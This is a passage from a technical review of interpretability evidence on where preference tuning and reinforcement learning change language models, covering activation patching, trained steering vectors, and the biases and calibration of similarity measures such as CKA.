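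2. Run the tuned model on the same texts and save its hidden states.
3. Run the base model again, but replace its hidden states at the chosen layer with the saved ones.
4. Let the base model's remaining layers finish the computation, and calculate the margin again.
5. Repeat this for every layer and average over many pairs of answers.

Suppose the margin is −2 in the base model and +4 in the tuned model. If copying the tuned model's layer 8 hidden states into the base model raises the base model's margin to +3, the patch reproduces 5 of the 6 units of difference, or 83%. The reverse patch, which copies the base model's hidden states into the tuned model, tests whether the tuned model's margin depends on the difference at that layer.

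A large effect from patching the hidden state at layer 8 shows that the changes up to that layer are enough to produce the effect, but those changes may have come from earlier layers. The hidden state includes the contributions of all the layers below, so replacing it joins the lower part of the tuned model to the upper part of the base model. To isolate layer 8, one would patch only the update that layer adds, or compare the effects of patching at layers 7 and 8.

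Patching the whole hidden state at the final layer, at every token, should reproduce nearly the whole effect whichever layers tuning changed, because only the last normalization and the output matrix remain. How the effect grows with depth is more informative. Suppose a model has 32 layers and tuning makes each of them push the hidden state 0.1 units further towards preferred answers. Patching the whole hidden state would then reproduce 25% of the effect at layer 8, 50% at layer 16 and 100% at layer 32, while patching any single layer's update would reproduce about 3%. If layer 8 had made the entire change, patching the whole hidden state would reproduce none of the effect before layer 8 and all of it from layer 8 onwards.

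### The case for a single layer

In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations from the Instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base model, a technique called patching. The test used 80 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Patching the middle layers of the 16-layer model increased the margin by which the base model favored the chosen answer over the rejected one, while patching early or late layers had little effect. *Alignment may be localized*, a forum post about the study, adds that removing or replacing the middle layers weakened the preference for the chosen answers.

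Chaudhury then used LASSO regression to find which layers' changes predicted the effect. For each pair, the predictors were the distances between the two models' hidden states at each layer. LASSO penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, −0.18.

In another test, four main components of the Instruct model's layer 9 activations reproduced the patching effect, with a mean of 161.6 versus 160.3 for the full activations. The paper concludes that preference alignment passes through a narrow bottleneck in the middle of the model.

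The regression gives little support to that conclusion. A negative coefficient means the effect was smaller for pairs where layer 8 had moved further, which would be strange if the reward were concentrated there. LASSO also tends to keep one of several closely related predictors and discard the rest. Distances at neighbouring layers are probably closely related, because each hidden state includes the ones below it, so layers 7 and 9 could still matter despite their zero coefficients. Refitting the regression on random subsets of the 80 pairs would show whether it consistently selects layer 8.

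The weak effect in the late layers is also puzzling. If the patch replaced the hidden state at every token, patching the last layer should have made the base model behave almost exactly like the Instruct model. The patch may have covered only some tokens. Or perhaps the two models had similar margins on these pairs, in which case the large effect in the middle layers came from joining parts of two different networks rather than from alignment.

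The effect is also implausibly large. A change of 160 in log-probability multiplies the relative odds of the preferred answer by roughly $10^{70}$. Answer length could explain this, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If a patch lowers every token's log-probability by 1 and the rejected answer is 160 tokens longer than the preferred one, the margin rises by 160 without any change in preference. Dividing each answer's total log-probability by its length in tokens would test this.

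The four components account for about 15% of the variance according to the text, but 0.986 according to the table. If the table is right, the components reproduce nearly all of the original activations, so we would expect the same effect. If the text is right, the patch discarded most of what distinguishes one word from another and still had the same effect, which suggests that the effect has little to do with the content of the answers. The components also come from the Instruct model's activations, not from the difference between the two models, so even if they show that the activations vary along few directions, they can't show that tuning changed few directions.

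It is also unclear what kind of training the experiment tested. The methods section describes the Instruct model as supervised fine-tuned, while the caption of the main figure labels the patch as going from DPO to the base model. Either way, comparing a pretrained model with an assistant can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of the assistant's other training. Patching between an SFT model and the DPO model trained from it would be a better comparison. Chaudhury acknowledges that the study covers only one model family and part of one dataset.

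### Late layers usually move furthest

Du and colleagues trained separate feature dictionaries at five depths of their 28-layer Qwen model. At each depth, they recorded the largest change in any feature's average activation during GRPO training:

| Layer | 6 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest feature drift | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

Drift should grow somewhat with depth, since each layer adds to the hidden state. But it stayed level up to layer 13 and more than tripled between layers 20 and 27. If every layer had contributed equally, it would have doubled between layers 6 and 13 and doubled again by layer 27. So either training changed the late layers' contributions more, or those layers amplified small changes from earlier layers.

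The measurement favours some kinds of change. Drift is measured at the last token of the prompt, where the late layers are already computing the first word of the answer, and this training mainly taught the model to format its answers. The largest drift in each layer reflects only one feature, so a layer where hundreds of features moved slightly would appear almost unchanged. The main dictionary, at layer 27, left 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

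The figures are useful only for comparing layers. Elsewhere the paper lists drifts of 0.2 to 0.8 for individual features at layer 27, so the 0.060 must be on a different scale.

CKA also fell most in the late layers after DPO on mathematics solutions. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found the same pattern after supervised fine-tuning, with the largest drops in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

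The pattern isn't universal, however. *GRAFT* compares four instruction-tuned models with versions that had also received preference training, which isolates the effect of preference tuning better than a comparison with a pretrained model would. It measures changes in the direction, rotation and spectrum of the hidden states across layers. The change was concentrated at layer 14, layer 20 or layers 29–30, depending on the architecture. Layer numbers alone don't show relative depth, since layer 14 is near the end of a 16-layer model but in the middle of a 32-layer one.

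The location may also depend on the prompts. On one of *GRAFT*'s measures, the change was 20 to 46 times as large for concepts about values as for factual ones. *GRAFT* proposes patching the layers it identified, which would test whether the changes there affect behaviour.

The base model may partly determine where the change appears. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues used CKA before any fine-tuning to find layers where a model's representation shifts sharply. Fine-tuning then affected those layers most. If reward training follows the same pattern, a peak in the change at a particular layer may reflect the pretrained network more than the reward.

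### Do the layers that change most matter most?

The layers that change most do not necessarily carry the most information about preferences. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on three models tuned with six algorithms. The probes separated preferred from rejected answers best in the early-to-middle or middle-to-late layers. PPO did not improve the separation over the baseline, and DPO reduced it in the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models. Preference tuning can therefore change a model's behaviour without making preferences easier to read from its hidden states.

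*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares the size of the change with causal importance. The study fine-tuned four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, then looked for the connections between components that each task relied on.

Patching every connection separately would be slow, so the study used edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from gradients. The researchers first removed the information that mattered for the task, for example by masking "tedious" in a film review. They measured how this changed the signal sent along each connection, and multiplied the change by the gradient of the task score with respect to that signal. In symbols, the importance of the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

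$$S_{u\to v}=\big|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}\cdot\Delta a_v]\,\big|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the task score and $\Delta a_v$ is the change in the input to $v$ that comes from corrupting $u$. If the gradient is 2 and the signal changes by 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. The estimate assumes that the score responds linearly, so the researchers checked the 400 highest-ranked connections with actual patching.

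Importance was concentrated in a few layers, and many layers contributed almost nothing. On a scale from 0 (one layer holds all the importance) to 1 (importance is spread evenly), the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. The important layers were often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. The study concludes that the size of an internal change is only weakly related to its causal relevance.

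This is a good reason not to assume that tuning had its effect in the layer with the lowest CKA. But the study measures how important a layer is to the tuned model's performance on the task, and the layer could have been just as important before tuning. Finding out which changes matter requires patching between the tuned and untuned versions of the model.

The top-ranked connections also differ less from the others than their ranking might imply. Patching the top 400 cut performance by 79% to 86%, but patching 400 random connections cut it by 44% to 67%.

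The researchers also froze the components that two tasks shared and trained the rest of the model on one of those tasks. This improved performance on the other task by 2% to 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, so changes to the shared components had caused some of the forgetting. No comparable test has yet shown which layers matter for a change caused by reward.

### One vector at one layer

Sinii and colleagues froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, which they added to every hidden state at one layer. They repeated this for each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks. Sampling picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, while greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Layer numbers start from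 0.

| | Qwen, sampling | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampling | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the first layer | 35.1 | 37.4 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| Vector at layer 16 (Qwen) or 9 (Llama) | 40.1 | 41.8 | 24.7 | 25.5 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Full training | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

With sampling, the best single vector recovered 87% of the gain from full training in Qwen and 88% in Llama. Even a vector at the first layer recovered 71% in Qwen and 63% in Llama. So the gain doesn't depend on one particular layer, although the last layer did much worse, especially in Llama.

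Part of this gain comes from making the model less random. Switching the untrained Llama model from sampling to greedy decoding raised its accuracy from 11.7% to 21.5%, slightly more than adding a vector at the first layer did. Under greedy decoding, the layer-9 vector recovered only 58% of the remaining gain in Llama, while the layer-16 vector in Qwen still recovered 80%.

A poor score at one layer doesn't prove that the layer is unimportant. In Qwen, vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%, compared with 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues traced the drop to the normalization step at the start of layer 25. When they inserted the vector just after that step, most of the performance returned.

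The researchers tested whether vectors at different layers all do the same thing, with an early vector passing up through the network unchanged to act as the later one. They tracked how each vector shifted the hidden states above it. At the next layer, the shifts were still nearly uniform across tokens, with cosines of at least 0.8 to their average. Further up in Qwen, the shifts varied more, with cosines as low as about 0.3, and were almost perpendicular to the vectors trained for those layers.

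By the end of the network, though, the effects had become similar again. In Qwen, the average shifts caused by vectors at different layers had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, so different layers can apparently produce a similar final result in different ways. The exception was the last layer's vector, whose cosine with the others was about 0.21. That vector works in a simpler way. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained Qwen model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

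### Why fixed vectors fail near the output

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, trained models with reinforcement learning, then trained vectors to make the original models imitate the reinforcement-trained ones. They tested five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. One fixed vector at each of several layers recovered over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks. Because the vectors acted together, this result bears on whether the change is confined to a few directions per layer, but not on whether it is confined to a few layers.

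When Cai and colleagues allowed changes at only one layer, adding a fixed vector worked well in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output. Updating the layer's weights, either fully or with a low-rank update, worked at every depth they tested. Changing a late layer can therefore produce the gain, but adding a fixed vector there is too limited.

The likely reason is that a late vector has few nonlinear layers above it to turn it into a different change for each token. To test the explanation, the researchers let the strength of the vector depend on the hidden state:

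$$h'=h+b\,\sigma(a\cdot h).$$

Here $b$ is a single direction, $a$ is another learned vector, and $\sigma$ limits the strength to between 0 and 1. Letting the strength vary by token improved performance at all four late layers tested, while a constant shift with the same number of parameters did not. At these layers, the learned strengths were mostly close to 0 or 1, so $b$ was added at almost full strength for some tokens and barely at all for others. Unlike a constant shift, this token-dependent shift changes the distances between token representations, even though it lies along one direction.

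Fixed vectors worked much less well when the model they were meant to imitate had not been trained with reinforcement learning. They also fell behind the other methods as the two models' output distributions moved further apart. A single vector may be enough because reinforcement learning usually keeps the model close to its starting point, rather than because reward creates a special geometry. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing models whose outputs had changed by the same amount, which the comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning also require.

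### More than one direction works

To test whether the successful directions were unique, Cai and colleagues trained a set of vectors, then trained further sets, each perpendicular to the earlier ones at every layer. On a science benchmark with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first set reached 67.5% accuracy on its own and the eighth reached 62.0%. One direction per layer was enough, and it did not have to be a particular one.

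Sinii and colleagues had less success with replacement vectors trained to be perpendicular to the originals at layers 14 and 15 of Qwen. Neither replacement matched the original's performance. The two studies may not conflict, because the later sets in the other experiment also did worse than the first, and they acted at several layers, which gave them more ways to compensate.

The directions aren't arbitrary, though. Cai and colleagues extracted vectors from models trained with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, and found that vectors from the same stage of the procedure pointed in similar directions. Models also transferred more of their gains between scientific subjects whose vectors were more alike, although this comparison covered only four subjects, which form six pairs.

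The vectors mostly avoided the directions along which the base model's hidden states vary most. Only 1% to 2% of their squared length lay in the top tenth of those directions, compared with 10% for a random vector. For the shifts during full reinforcement learning, this share also stayed below 10% while training was stable, and it rose before training collapsed. When the researchers removed the part of the gradient that lay in the top directions, training stayed stable for 2,000 steps and the scores kept improving. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model with little change along its dominant directions, and CKA detects such changes poorly.

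Some effects are harder to reproduce with a fixed direction. Du and colleagues had restored the formatting gain by adding a few feature directions to the base model, so they tried the same with a small set of features linked to arithmetic. Removing these features from the trained model lowered its accuracy on grade-school problems from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing formatting features changed it by 0.008. But activating the arithmetic features in the base model raised accuracy by at most 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from training.

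The trained model kept these features active throughout an answer, whereas in the base model they gradually faded. Imposing the features directly does not cause the model to sustain them, but a vector trained on reward might. This would explain how a single vector can improve mathematics scores so much without containing the arithmetic.

The evidence that the change is localized to a few units varies by model. Sinii and colleagues studied how the last layers of Qwen and Llama processed a vector from the layer before. In Qwen, they recovered the vector's whole effect by feeding it into one part of a single attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens), but in Llama no single head was enough.

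### Small changes at many layers

Weight changes can be widely spread even if the hidden states change most in one region. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the size of weight updates and found that ordinary DPO spread them fairly evenly over the layers, while a variant called TS-DPO concentrated them in the deeper ones. Both methods changed the MLP blocks more than the attention blocks.

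*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) looked for signs of harmful training in adapters, the small sets of weights that LoRA adds and trains. Four adapters were trained with DPO on reversed harmlessness preferences, and three with ordinary SFT. A classifier could tell the two groups apart from layer-by-layer patterns, but the signal was not concentrated in the early, middle or late layers. After 600 steps of DPO, when the model's behaviour had diverged most, overall measures such as the adapter's size and effective rank were still within 4% of the SFT average.

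With only seven adapters, this is weak evidence about DPO in general. The two groups also differed in both training method and content, so either could explain the signal. The adapters grew with the number of DPO steps in almost every part of the network, but LoRA adapters normally start with no effect and grow during training, so this growth alone doesn't show that every layer contributed to the new behaviour.

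Small weight changes spread across many layers can add up to a large change in the hidden states of later layers. In the study of toxicity in GPT-2, tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers together produced a shift that turned off toxic units in later layers. Measuring hidden states at the later layer would have shown one clear shift, although many layers had caused it.

Training can also work when most layers are frozen at any one time. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025), which applies DPO to selected blocks of layers, cites earlier work on a method called LISA. LISA chooses the frozen layers at random, and it can match or exceed full fine-tuning with the same memory budget. But it keeps changing which layers it freezes, so many layers may have changed by the end of training.

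Swapping weights between the base and tuned models would show whether changes in different layers each add part of the behavioural gain or can each produce it alone. For example, we could divide the model into four blocks of layers, then either restore the base weights in one block of the tuned model or put one block's tuned weights into the base model. We would measure how much of the gain remains in the first case and how much appears in the second.

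| How tuning produced the gain | Restore base weights in one block | Insert one tuned block into the base model |
|---|---|---|
| One block made the whole change | Lose all of the gain if it is that block, otherwise none | Get all of the gain if it is that block, otherwise none |
| Equal changes in all four blocks add up | Lose about a quarter | Get about a quarter |
| Each block's change is enough by itself | Lose almost nothing | Get almost all |

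The steering results resemble the last row, but researchers trained each of those vectors to work alone. In ordinary training, all the layers are trained together, and the effect of a change in one can depend on changes in the others. Real models may also combine these patterns. For example, one block might produce a new answer format while several blocks together improve the arithmetic.

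## How reliable are the similarity scores as measurements?

With few inputs and wide hidden states, the similarity score CKA can be close to 1 for two networks that have nothing in common. It can also stay near 1 after a representation has lost most of its directions. These errors cast doubt on many of the absolute scores for tuned models. They matter less for the finding that RLVR changes geometry less than SFT, as long as a study measured both methods on the same inputs.

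### Why unrelated networks can score 0.95

Suppose two unrelated networks each produce hidden states made of $p$ independent random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Recording the hidden states for $n$ inputs gives two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, whose similarity score should ideally be 0.

In the numerator of linear CKA, each entry of $Y^\top X$ is a sum of $n$ products of unrelated numbers. The sum averages 0, but its square averages $n$. There are $p^2$ entries, so

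$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Y^\top X\|_F^2 = np^2.$$

In the denominator, $X^\top X$ has $p$ diagonal entries, whose squares average $n^2+2n$, and $p(p-1)$ other entries, whose squares average $n$. Together they give

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X^\top X\|_F^2 = p(n^2+2n)+p(p-1)n = np(n+p+1),$$

and $Y$ gives the same. Dividing, and ignoring the slight effect of centering,

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{np^2}{np(n+p+1)}=\frac{p}{p+n+1}.$$

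With 4,096 units and 200 inputs, two unrelated networks have a similarity score of about 0.95. With 10,000 inputs the score is still 0.29, and it takes about 78,000 inputs to bring it below 0.05.

The agreement comes from the diagonals of the two tables of inner products, which record only that each input is similar to itself. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors have nearly equal lengths and are almost perpendicular. With 4,096 units, each diagonal entry is about 4,096, and the others are typically about 64 in size.

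Real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal direction, the same calculation replaces $p$ with

$$D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

which equals $p$ when all the variances are equal and approaches 1 when one direction dominates. A layer with 4,096 units but $D=20$ has a chance level of only 0.09 on 200 inputs. The width of a model therefore doesn't reveal how inflated its scores are.

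The bias doesn't disappear when two networks really are similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves, for a simple model in which two networks share part of their signal, that CKA approaches 1 as the networks get wider, whatever their true similarity. If $S$ is the true CKA and $b$ the chance level, the expected score in that model is approximately

$$S+(1-S)\,b.$$

At $b=0.95$, a true similarity of 0.5 produces a score of about 0.98, so the bias shrinks the distance from 1 to about a twentieth of its true size. This matters a lot for tuned models, because arguments about them are usually about how far a score falls below 1.

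### Correcting the bias

The standard repair removes the diagonals. Let $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ be the two tables of inner products with their diagonals set to zero, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. The debiased estimator replaces each term of CKA with

$$H_u(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1}{n-2}\right].$$

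The first term in the brackets compares the remaining entries, and the other two center the tables without using the diagonal entries. Debiased CKA is $H_u(K,L)/\sqrt{H_u(K,K)\,H_u(L,L)}$. Unrelated networks score close to 0, sometimes slightly below it.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) first tests the correction by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that have between 10 and 250,000 columns. The approximation the paper cites for unequal widths predicts that uncorrected CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 as the number of columns increases. In the test, debiased CKA stayed near 0 across the whole range.

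They then compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. One set of recordings used functional MRI and covered 720 images. The other used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and covered 1,854 images. As controls, they shuffled the brain responses among the images or replaced them with random numbers.

Uncorrected CKA scores were barely different for real and shuffled responses in the MRI data, and no different in the MEG data. Debiased CKA was 0 for both controls, slightly positive for the real MRI responses and 0 for the real MEG responses. The debiased scores also matched earlier findings that early visual areas resemble a network's lower layers and later areas its upper ones. That pattern wasn't visible in the uncorrected scores, partly because brain areas differ in size. The primary visual cortex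 averaged 997 measurement points, compared with 112 for one face-selective area. For random data, that difference alone would roughly double the score.

Murphy and colleagues noticed that uncorrected CKA gave different results for shuffled brain data and random numbers, and suggest that it is sensitive to some general structure in brain activity. The formula for $D$ offers a simpler explanation. Shuffling the images doesn't change the variance along each principal direction, so shuffled brain data keep their low $D$ and a fairly low chance level. The variance of independent random numbers is spread over many more directions, so their $D$ and chance level are higher. Matching the random numbers to each measurement point's mean and variance did not change their results, as one would expect if correlations between points keep $D$ low.

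### What a high score can miss

Debiasing doesn't make CKA more sensitive to weak directions. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components, weakest first, from the representations of BERT, an early language model with 768 units per layer. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. They also trained a probe to classify the sentiment of sentences, and it was 80% accurate before any deletion.

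| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50%, so by the time CKA detected a change, the probe on the last layer had lost more than half of its advantage over chance. Ding and colleagues summarize this result as CKA failing to detect changes outside the top ten components.

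The algebra explains why. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the centered activations, deleting the weakest components leaves scores of

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\sigma_i^4}{\sum_{\text{all}}\sigma_i^4}},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\sigma_i^2}},$$

where $s$ is Procrustes similarity. Suppose the variance of the $i$th of 768 components is proportional to $1/i$. Keeping only the strongest 23 lowers Procrustes similarity to 0.72 but CKA only to 0.99. One could delete about 640 of the 768 components and still have a CKA of 0.998.

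Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to the directions that matter most in the original representation, detected the deletions earliest. But it is oversensitive to random seeds: when it compared two BERT models trained from different seeds, it rated their seventh layers as less similar to each other than a seventh layer was to any other layer in the same model. Procrustes was the best compromise in these tests. However, Klabunde and colleagues collected rankings from many such tests and found that no measure generally stands out.

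The same study compared 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned on the same data from the same pretrained model with different random seeds. The copies performed similarly on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on one set of deliberately misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The further a copy's geometry was from that of the most accurate copy, the more their accuracy tended to differ, with rank correlations of 0.46 for CKA and 0.55 for Procrustes. When the pretraining seed also varied, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.25. So fine-tuning seeds can produce differences in geometry that matter for behaviour, and a single tuned model can't show which of its changes would recur in another run.

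### A few extreme values can decide the score

CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues, cited by Murphy and colleagues, found that moving the representations of a subset of inputs can change CKA substantially, and that one can raise or lower the score almost at will without changing what the network does.

For example, suppose the hidden states of 1,000 inputs vary equally along 100 directions and have a typical length of 10. If one input's hidden state moves 100 units along a new direction that later layers ignore, the network's outputs stay the same, but CKA falls to 0.71. If it moves 200 units, CKA falls to 0.25.

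Extreme values can hold a score up as well. Imagine a layer with 4,096 units in which one unit has a variance of 1,000 and the others have a variance of 1. If tuning preserves that unit and replaces the other 4,095 with unrelated noise, the true CKA is

$$\frac{1000^2}{1000^2+4095}\approx 0.996,$$

although the surviving unit accounts for only a fifth of the total variance. More inputs won't help, and neither will debiasing, because this is the correct value of CKA.

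Transformers have coordinates with extreme values, which is why Huh and colleagues clipped the largest values before comparing models. Centering removes a coordinate's influence if its value is the same for every input, so extreme values distort the score only if they vary across inputs. A simple check is to recalculate the score after clipping those values or scaling every coordinate to unit variance. If the score changes much, the original mostly reflected a handful of coordinates.

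### Calibration against shuffled inputs

A debiased formula exists for CKA but not for every measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* offers a general method, which works as follows:

1. Calculate the similarity score $s$ in the usual way.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each input's representation in one model is paired with some other input's in the second model, and calculate the score again.
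3. Repeat this at least 200 times, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report the calibrated score $\max\big(0,\,(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)\big)$.

With a threshold of 0.95, the method rescales a raw score of 0.97 to 0.40 and leaves a perfect score at 1. On synthetic data, its results closely matched those of debiased CKA.

Procrustes needs correcting for chance, much as CKA does, because one can rotate any small set of nearly perpendicular vectors of equal length onto any other. RSA's chance level stays near 0, and neighbour overlap's is $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on the model's width.

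Searching for the most similar pair of layers also inflates scores. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above the average one. The shuffled comparison therefore has to include the search, so the paper applies the same shuffle to every layer, recalculates all the pairs and records the maximum each time. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't remove the inflation.

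The paper used this procedure to re-examine the claim by Huh and colleagues that more capable language models represent the world more like vision models do. It compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned images. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
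| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap ($k=10$) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKNNA ($k=10$) | 0.87 | 0.87 |

After calibration, the trend in neighbours remained but the trend in overall geometry mostly disappeared, although correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are still weaker evidence of convergence. Debiased CKA still had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration, probably because debiasing each score doesn't correct for the search over layers. All 204 pairs also remained more similar than chance, but the paper disputes the claim that overall similarity grows with capability. It calls its alternative "Aristotelian", meaning that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

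After almost any fine-tuning, a model will still be more similar to its original version than a comparison with shuffled inputs would suggest by chance, so we learn little from a significant result. The shuffled scores are still useful for judging the size of a change, because they show what score to expect by chance. A drop from 1 to 0.97 is trivial if shuffled inputs score 0.1, but large if they score 0.95.

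The shuffling must also account for how the inputs are grouped. Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so treating each token as an independent input makes the threshold too low. Chan and colleagues used every token of at most a few dozen solutions, so the number of solutions may be a better measure of their sample size than the number of tokens. Shuffling whole solutions would be a fairer test, although solutions of different lengths can't be matched token for token.

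### The choice of inputs

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. Two models could be similar on one set and much less so on another. Scores were fairly stable for pairs with very high or very low average similarity and varied most for pairs in between. The pattern was similar for RSA, linear CKA, and a version of CKA that emphasizes nearby points.

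Even with a large sample, the similarity score depends on the kind of images used. The study found that 10,000 diverse images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million. But the same models may compare differently on satellite photographs.

Runwal and colleagues found that similarity scores in language models also depend on the input text. At the last layer of Granite-3.3, CKA between the base and mid-trained models was about 0.89 on Wikipedia and web text but 0.63 on mathematics problems. In LLaMA-3.1, the lowest score was instead on web text, at 0.71, compared with 0.78 on mathematics.

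Their scores for reinforcement learning also varied, but much less. The lowest CKA at any layer was 0.9999 for all three models on Wikipedia, and between 0.9993 and 0.9997 on mathematics problems. The shortfall from 1 was therefore roughly three to seven times as large on mathematics, though rounding makes the ratio imprecise. The mathematics inputs were problems without solutions. Reinforcement learning acts on the solutions a model writes, so comparing the models on those solutions could show a larger change.

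### Which results on tuned models hold up?

The CKA scores above 0.998 that Runwal and colleagues report for reinforcement learning are the most susceptible to finite-sample bias, because they were computed with the uncorrected formula on samples of 100 inputs, drawn repeatedly from 200. The scores varied by at most 0.0001 between samples, but every sample has the same bias, so the small variation shows that the scores are precise without showing that they are accurate. If the hidden states varied equally along 4,096 directions, unrelated representations would score 0.98 by chance, and a score of 0.9993 would correspond to a true similarity of about 0.97.

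The paper's mid-training results make such a high chance level unlikely. On the same mathematics problems, CKA between the base and mid-trained versions of Nemotron-H fell to 0.41 at one layer. Bias pushes scores up, so the chance level there was probably no higher than 0.41, unless mid-training had spread the activations over many more directions. With a chance level of 0.41, a score of 0.9993 corresponds to a true similarity of about 0.999. The conclusion that reinforcement learning changed the dominant geometry far less than mid-training therefore seems sound. The more serious problem is that these scores are insensitive to weak directions.

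*RL's Razor* compared RL and SFT from the same model on the same paragraphs, so its ranking of the two is fairly reliable, but its CKNNA scores of 0.94 for RL and 0.56 for SFT are hard to interpret. Its formula keeps only mutual neighbours, which tend to have large positive inner products in any model, and two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine even if they are unrelated. The expected cosine is 0.8 if each list's standard deviation is half its mean, and 0.5 if the standard deviation equals the mean. SFT's 0.56 could therefore be close to the chance level. CKNNA performed well under calibration, but that doesn't rule this out, because the calibration analysis used the original formula from Huh and colleagues rather than the one in *RL's Razor*.

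Even a matched comparison assumes that the chance level is about the same after both methods. Li and colleagues found that SFT increases the number of directions in use, which would raise the chance level for CKA and make the SFT model look more similar to the base model than it is. Researchers using CKA would then underestimate the difference between SFT and RLVR.

Chan and colleagues report a neighbour overlap of 0.484 for RLVR. Chance doesn't explain this overlap, but the score still needs a baseline from an equally large change to the network that is unrelated to reward.

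The subspace overlaps from Wang and colleagues probably err in the opposite direction, understating similarity. Principal directions are estimated from a limited set of examples, so subspaces fitted to different halves of the data would overlap by less than 1 even for a single unchanged model. If the base model's overlap with itself were 0.95, the overlap of 0.939 after DPO would show hardly any change. Splitting the examples in half would provide this baseline without further training.

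CKA in the late layers was about 0.45 after DPO on mathematics solutions. Finite-sample bias can't explain why the score was so low, because it would have raised it, but extreme values might. The score is also in the middle of the range, where similarity between vision models depended most on the choice of images.

| Result | Main doubt | Most useful repair |
|---|---|---|
| CKA above 0.998 after RL (Runwal and colleagues) | Weak directions may have changed | Debiased CKA and Procrustes on the model's own solutions |
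| CKNNA of 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT (*RL's Razor*) | Unknown chance level, unrelated text | Shuffled inputs, the original formula, text from the training task |
| Neighbour overlap of 0.484 after RLVR (Chan and colleagues) | No baseline for ordinary change | Repeated seeds and a control without a real reward |
| Subspace overlap of 0.939 after DPO (Wang and colleagues) | Estimation error lowers the score | Overlap between two halves of the base model's data |
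| CKA of 0.45 after DPO (mathematics solutions) | Extreme values, one set of inputs | Clipping, several kinds of text, a second measure |

Most of these studies compared each layer with the same layer of the starting model, so they avoided searching over pairs of layers. Claims about which layers tuning affects still involve a search over single layers. If a study measures 32 layers and highlights the one that changed most, some layer will stand out by chance. Runwal and colleagues took the minimum CKA over layers, which is conservative for a claim that little changed but would exaggerate a claim that one layer changed a lot.

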